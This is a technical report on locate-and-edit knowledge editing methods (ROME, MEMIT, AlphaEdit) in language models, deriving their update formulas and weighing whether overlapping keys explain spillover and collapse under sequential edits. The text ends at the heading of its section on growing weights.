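# Overlapping facts, growing weights and disabling edits as explanations for knowledge-edit spillover

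## How a fact is edited and what counts as spillover

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Language models learn facts from their training text and store them in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these facts are wrong from the start and others go out of date, but retraining a large model to correct a few of them is expensive. An editing method instead rewrites a small number of weight matrices, aiming to change one answer and leave the rest of the model's behavior as it was.

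Editing a fact often also changes behavior that should have stayed the same. A model edited to change the location of one landmark may misplace others. After several hundred edits, it may fail at tasks that involve none of the edited facts, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In this report, spillover means any change in a model's behavior that an edit causes and the edited fact does not imply.

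Spillover has three competing explanations. Stored facts may overlap, so that changing one also changes others. The edited weights may grow with each edit until they overwhelm the rest of the model. Or a few single edits may each be enough to break the model. Which explanation is right bears on whether a model's facts share storage with its learned values, meaning its dispositions about what to do or refuse and how to treat people. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

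All three explanations concern locate-and-edit methods, which pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and use a closed-form formula to compute their new weights in a single calculation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which can change thousands at once.

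### The layer as a store of pairs

These methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The example throughout is (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle), and the edit replaces Seattle with Paris.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix, W. Locate-and-edit methods change W. The input to W is called the key, and the output is called the value vector. In GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, each token's vector has 1,600 entries and each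 key has 6,400.

A matrix can store pairs of vectors, each made up of a key k and a value v. If the keys are perpendicular and of length one, the sum of the products vkᵀ over all pairs is a matrix that returns exactly the right value for every key. When there are more pairs than the matrix has room for, exact recall is impossible, and the natural substitute is the matrix with the smallest total squared error. Meng and his co-authors assume that training has made W the least-squares solution of WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values. Nobody can read K or V out of a trained model to check this assumption, so the main evidence for it is that the edits succeed.

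### One edit, in order

The first step in editing a fact is to choose a layer. For ROME, Meng and colleagues chose it by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one prompt. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the model usually no longer gives that answer. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector from the clean run, then record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighboring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6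 for the attention outputs.

They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL based on this evidence, because it is near the middle of the range where feed-forward layers mattered. The pattern has exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was the first word of the name. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, list trying every layer in turn as the alternative to causal tracing for picking a layer.

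To compute the key, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, and averages these vectors over the texts. Each text begins with a random prefix generated by the model, so that the key does not depend on one particular context. The number of prefixes is 50 in the paper's main text but 20 in its appendix, ten of five tokens and ten of ten. Averaging helps a little, since the combined editing score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without any prefix. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced disabling edits, the single edits that destroy a model's general abilities, to a bug in the code, which mixed averaged keys with unaveraged ones.

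A transformer of this kind passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the relation comes after the subject, so it cannot influence the key. The key therefore represents the Space Needle in general, and questions about its height or its architect produce much the same key. The value vector has to encode the relation and the new object.

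ROME finds that vector, v, by gradient descent, a method of repeated small improvements. It keeps all weights fixed and adjusts the output of the chosen layer at the subject's last token to make "Paris" as probable as possible after the prompt, again across random prefixes. A further term in the loss penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps.

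What remains is to solve for new weights. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that keeps the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible while returning exactly v for the key k. The answer is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C = KKᵀ is the key covariance, a matrix that summarizes which keys occur in ordinary text. The derivation is short. The old matrix satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, the standard condition for a least-squares solution. Adding the constraint Ŵk = v with a Lagrange multiplier Λ turns this into ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtraction leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so the change must have the form Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the constraint then fixes Λ.

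The column vector v − Wk is the edit residual, the difference between the target value vector and the one the matrix currently returns for the key k. It sets the direction in which outputs move. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which inputs the edit affects and how strongly. Dividing the product of the two vectors by the number kᵀC⁻¹k scales it so that the output for k becomes v. A column times a row is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

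Any other key k′ receives the same residual multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k. The overlap explanation is based on this fraction, called the overlap coefficient p.

### The covariance, and whitening

Because the stored keys can't be accessed directly, ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processes Wikipedia articles. The sample includes every token of the text, both names and ordinary words. C is "uncentered" because it averages products of key entries without first subtracting their means.

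A small example shows the effect of C⁻¹. Suppose keys have two entries and ordinary text uses the first far more heavily than the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the edited key be (1, 1). Without C, the key (1, 0) would receive half of the residual. With C⁻¹, it receives about 1 percent, while the key (0, 1) receives 99 percent. The edit thus moves into directions that ordinary text seldom uses, which protects frequent keys more than rare ones. The name of another Seattle landmark makes up a tiny part of any Wikipedia sample, so if its key resembles that of the Space Needle, the covariance does little to protect it.

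Whitening expresses the same idea through a change of coordinates. It rescales a set of vectors so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix, which here means replacing each key k with C^(−1/2)k. The whitened keys vary equally in every direction, and kᵀC⁻¹k′ becomes the ordinary inner product of the two whitened keys. Two facts are then independent under a ROME edit exactly when their whitened keys are perpendicular. Keys that look well separated before whitening can overlap afterward, and vice versa.

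### MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit

MEMIT drops the demand that the new fact fit exactly. It minimizes a sum of two terms:

λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

The matrix K₀ holds keys whose outputs should stay the same, and the term that contains it is the preservation term. K₁ holds the keys of all the facts in the batch and V₁ their target value vectors; they make up the memorization term. With C now standing for the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, the solution is

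Ŵ = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The constant λ sets how heavily the method penalizes changes to old outputs. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When they raised λ, the model kept more of its original behavior, but the edits were less effective.

For a single fact, the formula reduces to ROME's with λ added to the denominator, so the change is the residual times (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k). The update points in the same direction as ROME's but falls somewhat short of the target. As this similarity suggests, the methods perform alike on single edits. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) restricted both methods to one layer and made 1,000 separate edits. On GPT-2 XL the combined scores were 89.57 for ROME and 89.51 for MEMIT, and on GPT-J both reached 92.34. The paper also introduced EMMET, which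 applies ROME's exact constraint to a whole batch of facts.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It closes a sixth of the gap at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. It recomputes the keys after each layer, because changing a layer alters the activations in every layer above it.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a projection to MEMIT's objective to confine the change to the null space of the preserved keys, which is the set of directions those keys do not use. Multiplying such a change by a preserved key gives zero, so the output for that key stays the same.

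### Superposition

The number of unused directions in a layer depends on how many features the model stores in it. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a landmark". In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

Three neurons have room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network has to represent six features with them, some of the features' directions must overlap. The most even arrangement places them along the six lines joining opposite corners of an icosahedron, any two of which meet at about 63 degrees. Reading one feature then also picks up about 45 percent of the signal of any other feature active at the same time. In thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can lie close to 90 degrees apart.

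Interference of this kind does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this with small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When features were often active, a network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. As sparsity rose, it represented more features than it had dimensions, with some interference. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the represented features can all be perpendicular until they outnumber the dimensions, after which they have to overlap.

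The update formulas use keys, which anyone can record from a model. Superposition concerns features, which are harder to identify, so an overlap between keys isn't always evidence of superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features. That is possible in a toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units but impossible in a real language model.

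### Wanted consequences and three kinds of damage

Some changes to related facts should follow from an edit, and these don't count as spillover. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France rather than the United States. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) cites earlier work that calls such changes ripple effects, with the example of a country's new president. After that edit, a question about the president's birthplace should yield the new president's birthplace.

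The line between an edit's proper consequences and spillover is not always sharp. The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle, so if an edit places it in Paris, it is unclear whether the model should also move the fair to Paris or treat the tower as having been moved there. Most editing experiments use false facts like this one, for which the proper consequences are partly a matter of choice. The clear cases are enough for most purposes. Spillover includes any change in where the model places Seattle's other landmarks and any loss of skill at judging film reviews.

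The mildest form of damage is a changed answer about a related subject. When Meng, Bau and their co-authors edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, two of the methods they compared with ROME also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. ROME left Millikan's field unchanged. Spillover can also affect the edited subject itself. After a ROME edit that assigned the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The researchers call this essence drift. It is understandable because one key serves every relation of the subject, so a new value vector for that key can change more than the developer's name.

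Slow loss of general abilities is a different kind of damage because it appears in tasks unrelated to any edit, such as sentiment classification and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In a sudden collapse, the model loses nearly all its abilities at once, often repeats a single word, and can no longer be edited successfully. An explanation for confused landmarks may not explain a collapse, and much of the disagreement over what causes spillover arises because experiments measured different kinds of damage.

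### How researchers score an edit

Most of the scores come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng, Bau and their co-authors built for ROME. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object (Paris) is more probable than the true one (Seattle) on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score is the same share on rewordings of that prompt. The neighborhood score is the share of prompts about related subjects (other things in Seattle) for which the true object is still more probable than the new one. The combined editing score is the harmonic mean of these three. Generation entropy measures the variety of two-word and three-word sequences in text the model writes, and falls when the text turns repetitive.

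Locality is a general term for how well an edited model keeps its old answers to prompts the edit should not affect, and papers compute it in more than one way. The neighborhood score compares only two candidate answers, so a model that now places a Seattle market in Chicago still passes if it rates Seattle above Paris. The corresponding score on zsRE, an older set of question-and-answer facts, is called specificity and requires the model's top answer to an unrelated question to be correct. The GPT-J figures that Meng and colleagues report in the MEMIT paper show how much the two scores differ. MEMIT made its 10,000 edits together, while ROME made them one after another.

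| Score | Unedited GPT-J | After 10,000 MEMIT edits | After 10,000 ROME edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (CounterFact) | 15.2 | 98.9 | 50.2 |
| Paraphrase score (CounterFact) | 17.7 | 88.6 | 50.4 |
| Neighborhood score (CounterFact) | 83.5 | 73.7 | 50.2 |
| Generation entropy (CounterFact) | 622.4 | 619.9 | 589.6 |
| Specificity (zsRE) | 27.0 | 26.6 | 0.9 |

Making 10,000 edits with MEMIT did almost no harm by the zsRE measure but lowered the neighborhood score by nearly ten points. One dataset's edits insert true facts and the other's insert false ones, but much of the gap probably comes from the test prompts. The ROME paper warns that zsRE specificity is an insensitive measure of damage because its questions are drawn at random, whereas edits mostly disturb neighboring subjects.

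All three CounterFact comparisons in the ROME column are at 50. A model whose probabilities had turned to noise would get each two-way comparison right about half the time, so a neighborhood score of 50 can mean that the model is completely broken. The 75.4 that GPT-2 XL scores after one ROME edit should be compared with the unedited model's 78.1 rather than 100, because the unedited model already gets some of these facts wrong. The edit therefore lowers the score by 2.7 points.

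The published definitions vary. Gupta and colleagues, in the framework paper, describe the neighborhood score as the percentage of neighboring facts that "remain unaltered post-edit". Taken literally, this compares the model's answers before and after the edit, so an unedited model would score 100. But they report 75.3 for ROME on GPT-2 XL, close to the original paper's 75.4, so they most likely computed the two-way comparison instead. Comparing locality scores from different papers is safe only after checking the formula, the prompts and the unedited baseline.

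### Gradual loss, then collapse

A single edit does modest harm by any of these measures. The serious damage appears under sequential editing, in which each edit starts from the already edited model. Batch editing instead solves for many facts in one update. In their study of forgetting, Gupta and colleagues applied ROME sequentially to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts with no subject repeated within a sample. Along the way, they tested each model on new edits, earlier edits and four language tasks: sentiment, paraphrase detection, inference between sentences, and grammatical acceptability.

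The damage came in two phases. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the neighborhood score fell steadily, the model gradually lost more of the facts from earlier edits, and its results on the language tasks declined. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, the model lost most of the edited facts, could no longer do any of the four tasks, and became harder to edit.

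When MEMIT was applied to GPT-J one fact at a time, the model lost about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME, and its collapse began later, after roughly 1,400 edits. GPT-J kept its performance on the language tasks for most of those edits, whereas GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases well before it collapsed. The experiments cover two models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, neither trained for conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may respond differently.

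Each of the three explanations fits part of this curve. Overlap between keys would produce the steady decline, since every edit would pass a fraction of its change to other facts, but it doesn't obviously explain a sudden drop. The distance between the edited and original weights rose gradually and then jumped at the collapse, which fits the growing-weights explanation. A single disabling edit would produce the same jump, and Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found ROME edits that wrecked a previously unedited model.

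## The case that overlapping facts cause the damage

Sequential editing degrades a model gradually before the model fails. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this decline to the way models store facts. An edit to one fact also changes the output for every other fact whose key overlaps with the edited key. A model that knows many facts cannot keep all their keys from overlapping, so each edit disturbs other facts a little, and over hundreds of edits the disturbances add up until the model forgets. This explanation depends only on the update formula behind ROME and MEMIT and some overlap between keys, not on faulty code or an unlucky choice of facts. Researchers can measure the overlap without editing anything.

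### From one edit to many

Let W₀ be the original matrix and Wᵢ the matrix after edit i. Edit i has a key kᵢ and a target value vector vᵢ. Its edit residual is δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ, which depends on all the earlier edits through Wᵢ₋₁. Each ROME edit adds one rank-one term, so the matrix after n edits is the original plus n terms:

Wₙ = W₀ + Σᵢ δᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ), with i running from 1 to n

Now take a fact that nobody edited, such as the location of Pike Place Market in Seattle, and call its key kⱼ. Before the edits, the matrix returned W₀kⱼ for this key. Multiplying the last equation by kⱼ and subtracting W₀kⱼ gives the drift, the total change in the output for the untouched fact:

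Wₙkⱼ − W₀kⱼ = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ

Each edit shifts the output for Pike Place Market in the direction of that edit's residual. The overlap coefficient, p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, determines the size of the shift. If p is 0.1, an edit to the Space Needle also shifts the output for Pike Place Market by a tenth of the change meant for the Space Needle.

This equation is exact for ROME. A key depends only on weights that come before W, and editing W doesn't change those weights, so kⱼ stays the same no matter how many edits are made. The equation is only approximate for MEMIT, because its edits to lower layers change the keys in higher layers. MEMIT's constant λ also weakens each push but never reduces it to zero, so MEMIT disturbs the same facts as ROME, but less.

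Facts that earlier edits inserted drift in the same way, with one difference. Right after edit j, the matrix returns exactly vⱼ for kⱼ, so only later edits can spoil it:

Wₙkⱼ − vⱼ = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, with i running from j + 1 to n

In a sequence of 100 edits, the first can be disturbed by 99 later edits and the last by none, so earlier edits should suffer more. Sample answers in *HiEdit* (2026) fit this prediction. After up to 20,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using several methods including AlphaEdit, the failures particularly affected earlier edits. This pattern lends the overlap explanation only modest support, because anything that harms the model over time would also leave the oldest edits in the worst state.

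### When the drift is zero

After a single edit, the drift in the output for kⱼ is p(k₁, kⱼ)δ₁. The residual δ₁ is never zero, since no edit is needed when the matrix already returns the target, so the drift is zero exactly when p is zero. With several edits, the changes to one fact's output could cancel. But for the output for kⱼ to stay the same after every edit, each change must be zero, and so must each p.

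Since p is zero only when two keys are perpendicular after whitening, for every edit to spare every other fact, all of a model's whitened keys would have to be perpendicular to one another.

No large model can meet that condition. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries each, so at most 6,400 of them can be mutually perpendicular. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, count 20,391 different subjects in CounterFact alone. If each subject has its own key, some keys must overlap in any layer of GPT-2 XL. The Welch bound, a standard inequality about sets of directions, implies that the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two of 20,391 directions in 6,400 dimensions is at least 0.010. Randomly chosen directions come close to this minimum, with a typical cosine of 1/√6,400, or 0.0125.

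Hu and colleagues identify this crowding with superposition. On their account, lossless editing is possible in a model without superposition but never in one with it. The derivation holds whether or not overlap between keys amounts to superposition. It proves that edits cannot be perfectly clean, but overlap explains why models fail after a few hundred edits only if it is also large enough and the pushes add up fast enough.

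### How fast the drift grows

Suppose that every edit overlaps with the untouched key by p = 0.1 and that every residual has length 10. Each edit then moves the untouched output by 0.1 × 10 = 1. If 100 edits all move the output in the same direction, it moves by 100. If their directions are random and independent, most of the movement cancels and the output ends up about √100 = 10 from where it started.

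The squared length of the drift separates these two kinds of growth:

‖Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ²‖δᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ₗ pᵢpₗ(δᵢ·δₗ)

Here pᵢ is short for p(kᵢ, kⱼ). The first sum has n nonnegative terms and on its own makes the drift grow with the square root of n. The second has n(n − 1) terms, one for each ordered pair of different edits. If these are positive on average, they soon dominate and the drift grows in proportion to n. If they cancel out, they contribute nothing.

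Hu and colleagues claim that the interference will "accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity". They also report that p has a mean of zero, which is hard to reconcile with linear growth. If p averages zero, the effects of different edits partly cancel even when the residuals are perfectly parallel, and the drift grows only with the square root of the number of edits. But a small nonzero average is enough to restore linear growth. The last column of the table assumes parallel residuals and values of p that average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

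| Edits | Drift if all pushes align | Drift if directions are independent | Drift if residuals align but p averages only 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 |

With the smaller average, the drift looks like a random walk for the first hundred edits or so and then becomes linear. In a plot, a distribution of p with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from one centered on zero, so the reported zero mean does not refute the claim of linear drift. That mean also pools all pairs of facts. One untouched key might overlap positively with most edited keys and another negatively, and the pooled average could still be zero while both drifted linearly. Averaging p separately for each untouched key would show whether the drift is linear.

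The pushes can also align when p and the residuals vary together. Suppose a researcher moves fifty Seattle landmarks to Paris, one at a time. Their keys probably all overlap positively with the key for Pike Place Market, and their residuals all raise the probability of "Paris". The market's output would then move steadily toward Paris. Linear growth is therefore plausible when closely related facts are edited in a similar way. CounterFact samples mix many subjects, relations and new objects, so most of their pushes are less likely to align.

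A residual is designed to be long enough to change an answer, so a drift of about that length is a natural threshold for damage. Aligned pushes reach it after 1/p edits and independent pushes after 1/p². That is 10 or 100 edits for p = 0.1, and 80 or 6,400 for the chance overlap of 0.0125 in GPT-2 XL. In the sequential ROME experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the models collapsed somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, too early for chance overlap with independent pushes to be the cause. Even 6,400 is probably an underestimate, since a drift in a random direction is less likely to change an answer than a residual aimed at one. The overlap explanation therefore needs pushes that align, keys that overlap more than chance, or residuals that grow as editing goes on.

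The experiment that Hu and colleagues cite for the linear claim doesn't settle it. They edited GPT-J with ROME, one fact after another, and tested it on a separate set of unrelated facts. The model's confidence in the right answers to the test facts fell until it had forgotten them. This confirms that continued editing erases unrelated facts, but they recorded probabilities rather than p or the drift, so the result is compatible with linear growth, square-root growth or some other cause altogether. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a worst-case bound on the size of the weights that also grows linearly for editors that ignore past edits, but the weights themselves may grow more slowly, and the bound holds only while keys and residuals stay bounded.

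*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) splits the disturbance of an edited fact into the same two factors, the overlap of keys and the overlap of residuals. On GPT-2 XL, the signed key factor, averaged over pairs of edits, was much larger for MEMIT than for AlphaEdit, which suggests that positive and negative overlaps don't cancel under MEMIT. Reducing the overlap of residuals helped much less on zsRE than on CounterFact, and the paper attributes this to the greater similarity among CounterFact's objects. If that explanation is right, edits that aim at similar answers do push in similar directions.

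In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured residuals directly, using 2,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-following model with about 7 billion parameters. They computed the inner product of the residuals for 500,000 sampled pairs. Its absolute value averaged 541, with a median of 442, so the residuals are plainly not perpendicular. But the absolute value doesn't show whether two residuals reinforce or oppose each other, and the angle between them can't be calculated from the inner product without their lengths. The figures also don't establish the rate of growth.

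### How much facts overlap in real models

To measure p, Hu and colleagues collected the CounterFact facts that all their models complete correctly and drew 128 of them at random. They recorded each subject's key in every layer, estimated C from Wikipedia text as ROME does, and computed p for all pairs, which gives a 128 by 128 matrix for each layer of each model. The diagonal entries are 1 because every key overlaps fully with itself. The other 16,256 measure how strongly an edit to one fact would affect another. They repeated the calculation with 16 to 128 facts and found that the shape of the distribution settled before 128.

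They did this for eleven open models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama-2, and GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest, Llama-2-13B, has 13 billion parameters. They did not include GPT-2 XL, on which Meng and colleagues developed ROME.

Off-diagonal entries were nonzero in every layer of every model. Their distribution had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so most pairs of facts barely overlap and a few overlap strongly. The paper lists the 20 largest entries at layer 0, the first layer, for four of the models. In GPT-J, 14 entries round to 1.00, the next is 0.13, and the twentieth is 0.07. Only 18 of more than 16,000 ordered pairs reach 0.1, the value used in the example above.

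The coefficient is asymmetric because its denominator contains only the edited key. In GPT-2 Large, an edit to a fact about Internet Explorer 6 would pass 68 percent of its change to Internet Explorer 5, but an edit in the other direction would pass only 50 percent. Within a pair, the spillover is larger when the edited fact is the one with the shorter whitened key. If the untouched key is long enough, p can exceed 1, and the untouched fact then changes more than the edited one.

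The few large entries may matter more than the thousands of small ones. GPT-J's 14 entries at 1.00 form seven pairs, one of which is the University of Washington in two different wordings. Excluding that pair leaves 12 entries, about one in 1,350. At that rate, after 1,000 edits to randomly chosen subjects, the average untouched fact would have been changed at nearly full strength 0.7 times, and each such change replaces much of what the model returns for that fact. The number of overwritten facts would then grow in proportion to the number of edits, even if the drift of a typical fact did not. This is probably the most defensible version of the linear claim, but it assumes that layer 0 resembles the layers that editors change. It also assumes that the matching pairs reflect shared facts, which is doubtful for a pair like Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1.

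Hu and colleagues compare models by kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape that is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few lie far away. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size within each family, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models. The researchers read high kurtosis as weak overlap and conclude that larger models store facts more separately, that facts overlap more in later layers, and that the Llama-2 design increases overlap. They explain the difference between layers with a result from toy networks, where superposition is more likely when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. In their account, early layers handle syntactic features, which are often active, while later layers handle features of meaning, each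 of which is active only occasionally.

Kurtosis is a poor measure of overlap, though. If every value of p were ten times as large, the edits would do ten times the damage, but the kurtosis would not change. A few very large entries also raise kurtosis. If 14 of 16,256 entries were 1 and the rest were 0, it would be about 1,160, compared with 3 for a bell curve. The mean and mean square of p would be more useful because they appear directly in the formula for the drift.

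The lists of largest entries give better support for the claim that overlap falls as models get larger. The twentieth-largest value at layer 0 is 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. But larger models also have longer keys, and random vectors overlap less when they have more dimensions, so overlap would decline somewhat even if training did nothing to keep facts apart.

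If overlap sets the limit, models with less of it should withstand more edits. The evidence is mixed. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, GPT-J kept its abilities longer than the smaller GPT-2 XL. But Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did worse than GPT-2 XL, even though it is five times as large. After 3,000 sequential MEMIT edits from CounterFact, GPT-2 XL still gave the new object as its top answer for 26 percent of the edited facts, while Llama-3-8B did so for none. Cao and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B is more sensitive because its weights span a smaller range of values. The two models belong to different families, so this result doesn't contradict a trend within one family, but it shows that something other than size can decide the outcome.

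For Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues also measured the angles between keys in the last layer. After whitening, most pairs were close to 90 degrees apart, with a long tail of smaller and larger angles. The raw keys showed no such tendency. Whitening itself causes some of this difference, because it shrinks the directions that keys share.

A sample of 128 facts contains few neighbors of any one subject. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) searched more widely, comparing the whitened keys of CounterFact subjects with those of unrelated texts. Many of these texts had keys extremely similar to a subject's. Michael Jordan's key, for example, was close to the key of a text related to Kobe. The paper also found that rewording a subject or shuffling its words usually cut the similarity to the original key from 1.0 to below 0.4. Overlap depends on wording as well as subject, so using a single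 value of p for each pair of facts is a simplification. An edit might leave a neighboring fact intact in one phrasing and damage it in another.

### Whether overlap predicts the damage

In the abstract of the published paper, Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason for the failure of lifelong editing", their term for sequential editing over a model's lifetime. Their derivation shows that overlap is sufficient for some spillover, and their measurements show that overlap exists, but they never connect either finding to the damage that actual edits do. They measured p in unedited models, and when they edited GPT-J, they didn't check whether test facts with a higher p were damaged more.

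A researcher could run the missing test simply by editing one fact, recording the change in the probability of the right answer for a few thousand others, and plotting it against p. After a long sequence of edits, the predicted drift of each fact, Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ, should distinguish the facts the model has lost from those it has kept. If losses were unrelated to the predicted drift, overlap could not be the main cause.

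Duan and colleagues came closest to such a test. They built a dataset of 4,503 subjects, with an average of 4.9 facts about each, and compared same-subject edits with an equal number of edits to different subjects. Two edits to the same subject have nearly the same key, so p between them is close to 1. On GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, sharing a subject clearly lowered the scores of ROME, MEMIT and PMET, another locate-and-edit method. The scores of three methods of other kinds hardly changed, but those methods were also less successful at editing to begin with.

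Another experiment isolated the effect of the last edit in a sequence. The first edit scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. The researchers also made pairs of MEMIT edits to GPT-J and plotted the first edit's success against the cosine similarity of the two keys. When both edits were about the same subject, the cosine was close to 1 and the first edit succeeded much less often. This is good evidence that overlapping keys harm earlier edits, since the number of edits is the same in both conditions. It is a limited test of p, however, because the cosine is that of the raw keys rather than the whitened ones, and because the data fall into two groups, same subject and different subject, with little in between. The steep part of the curve that the drift formula predicts, from p = 0.05 to p = 0.5, remains untested.

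The same study varied the number of facts edited per subject from one to three while keeping the total number of edits the same. Edits became less successful as the facts became denser, but the neighborhood score stayed level, and so did perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text. More overlap among the edits therefore made the model forget edits without making its other knowledge or general abilities worse. Overlap with untouched keys could still cause the wider damage, because denser edits don't necessarily overlap more with unrelated facts. But the best evidence for the overlap explanation concerns the loss of earlier edits.

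Experiments that change the residuals provide a different kind of evidence. In the drift formula, p only scales a push, so keeping the residuals from aligning should reduce the damage even if the keys overlap as before. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding a method to AlphaEdit, which already reduces the overlap between keys but still deteriorates over long sequences of edits. Before each edit, their method checks how far earlier edits have moved the output for the new key. If the movement is unusually large compared with a running average, the method restricts the new residual to directions that earlier residuals have used little or not at all. After 3,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object was the top answer for 94 percent of the edited CounterFact facts, compared with 86 percent for AlphaEdit alone. On Llama-3-8B, the method also kept performance closer to the unedited model's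 on four of the six language tasks.

Chen and colleagues made residuals sparser instead. They added a penalty that pushes the less important entries of the residual toward zero while MEMIT searches for the value vector. They did not change the edited layers or the covariance settings. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average inner product between residuals fell from 541 to 251. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, the model's top answer to unrelated prompts matched the unedited model's 70 percent of the time, up from 42 percent with plain MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, the gain was smaller, from 63 to 67 percent.

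Both results fit the drift formula, but they count against the stronger claim that the damage depends only on overlap between keys, since in each case most of the improvement came from changing the residuals. Neither shows conclusively that the improvement came from alignment rather than length. Removing part of a vector usually shortens it, and shorter residuals would reduce the damage whatever their direction. Chen and colleagues reply that the largest entries kept their full size and that a stronger penalty on overall length made editing worse. Even so, some of the halving in the inner products must come from the smaller entries they removed.

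Overlap can also explain why the collapse is sudden even though the drift builds up slowly. A model keeps giving the right answer until the drift exceeds the margin by which that answer leads, so steady drift can do little visible harm for a long time and then flip many answers within a short stretch of edits. Cao and colleagues observed a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, where the success of the edits declined slowly as the average disturbance of the edited facts increased, then fell sharply once the disturbance passed a certain level. But their measure of disturbance is based on the squared length of the drift, which also increases when the residuals get longer. The same curve would therefore appear if the keys overlapped no more than before and each new edit changed the weights more.

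## The case that growing weights cause the damage

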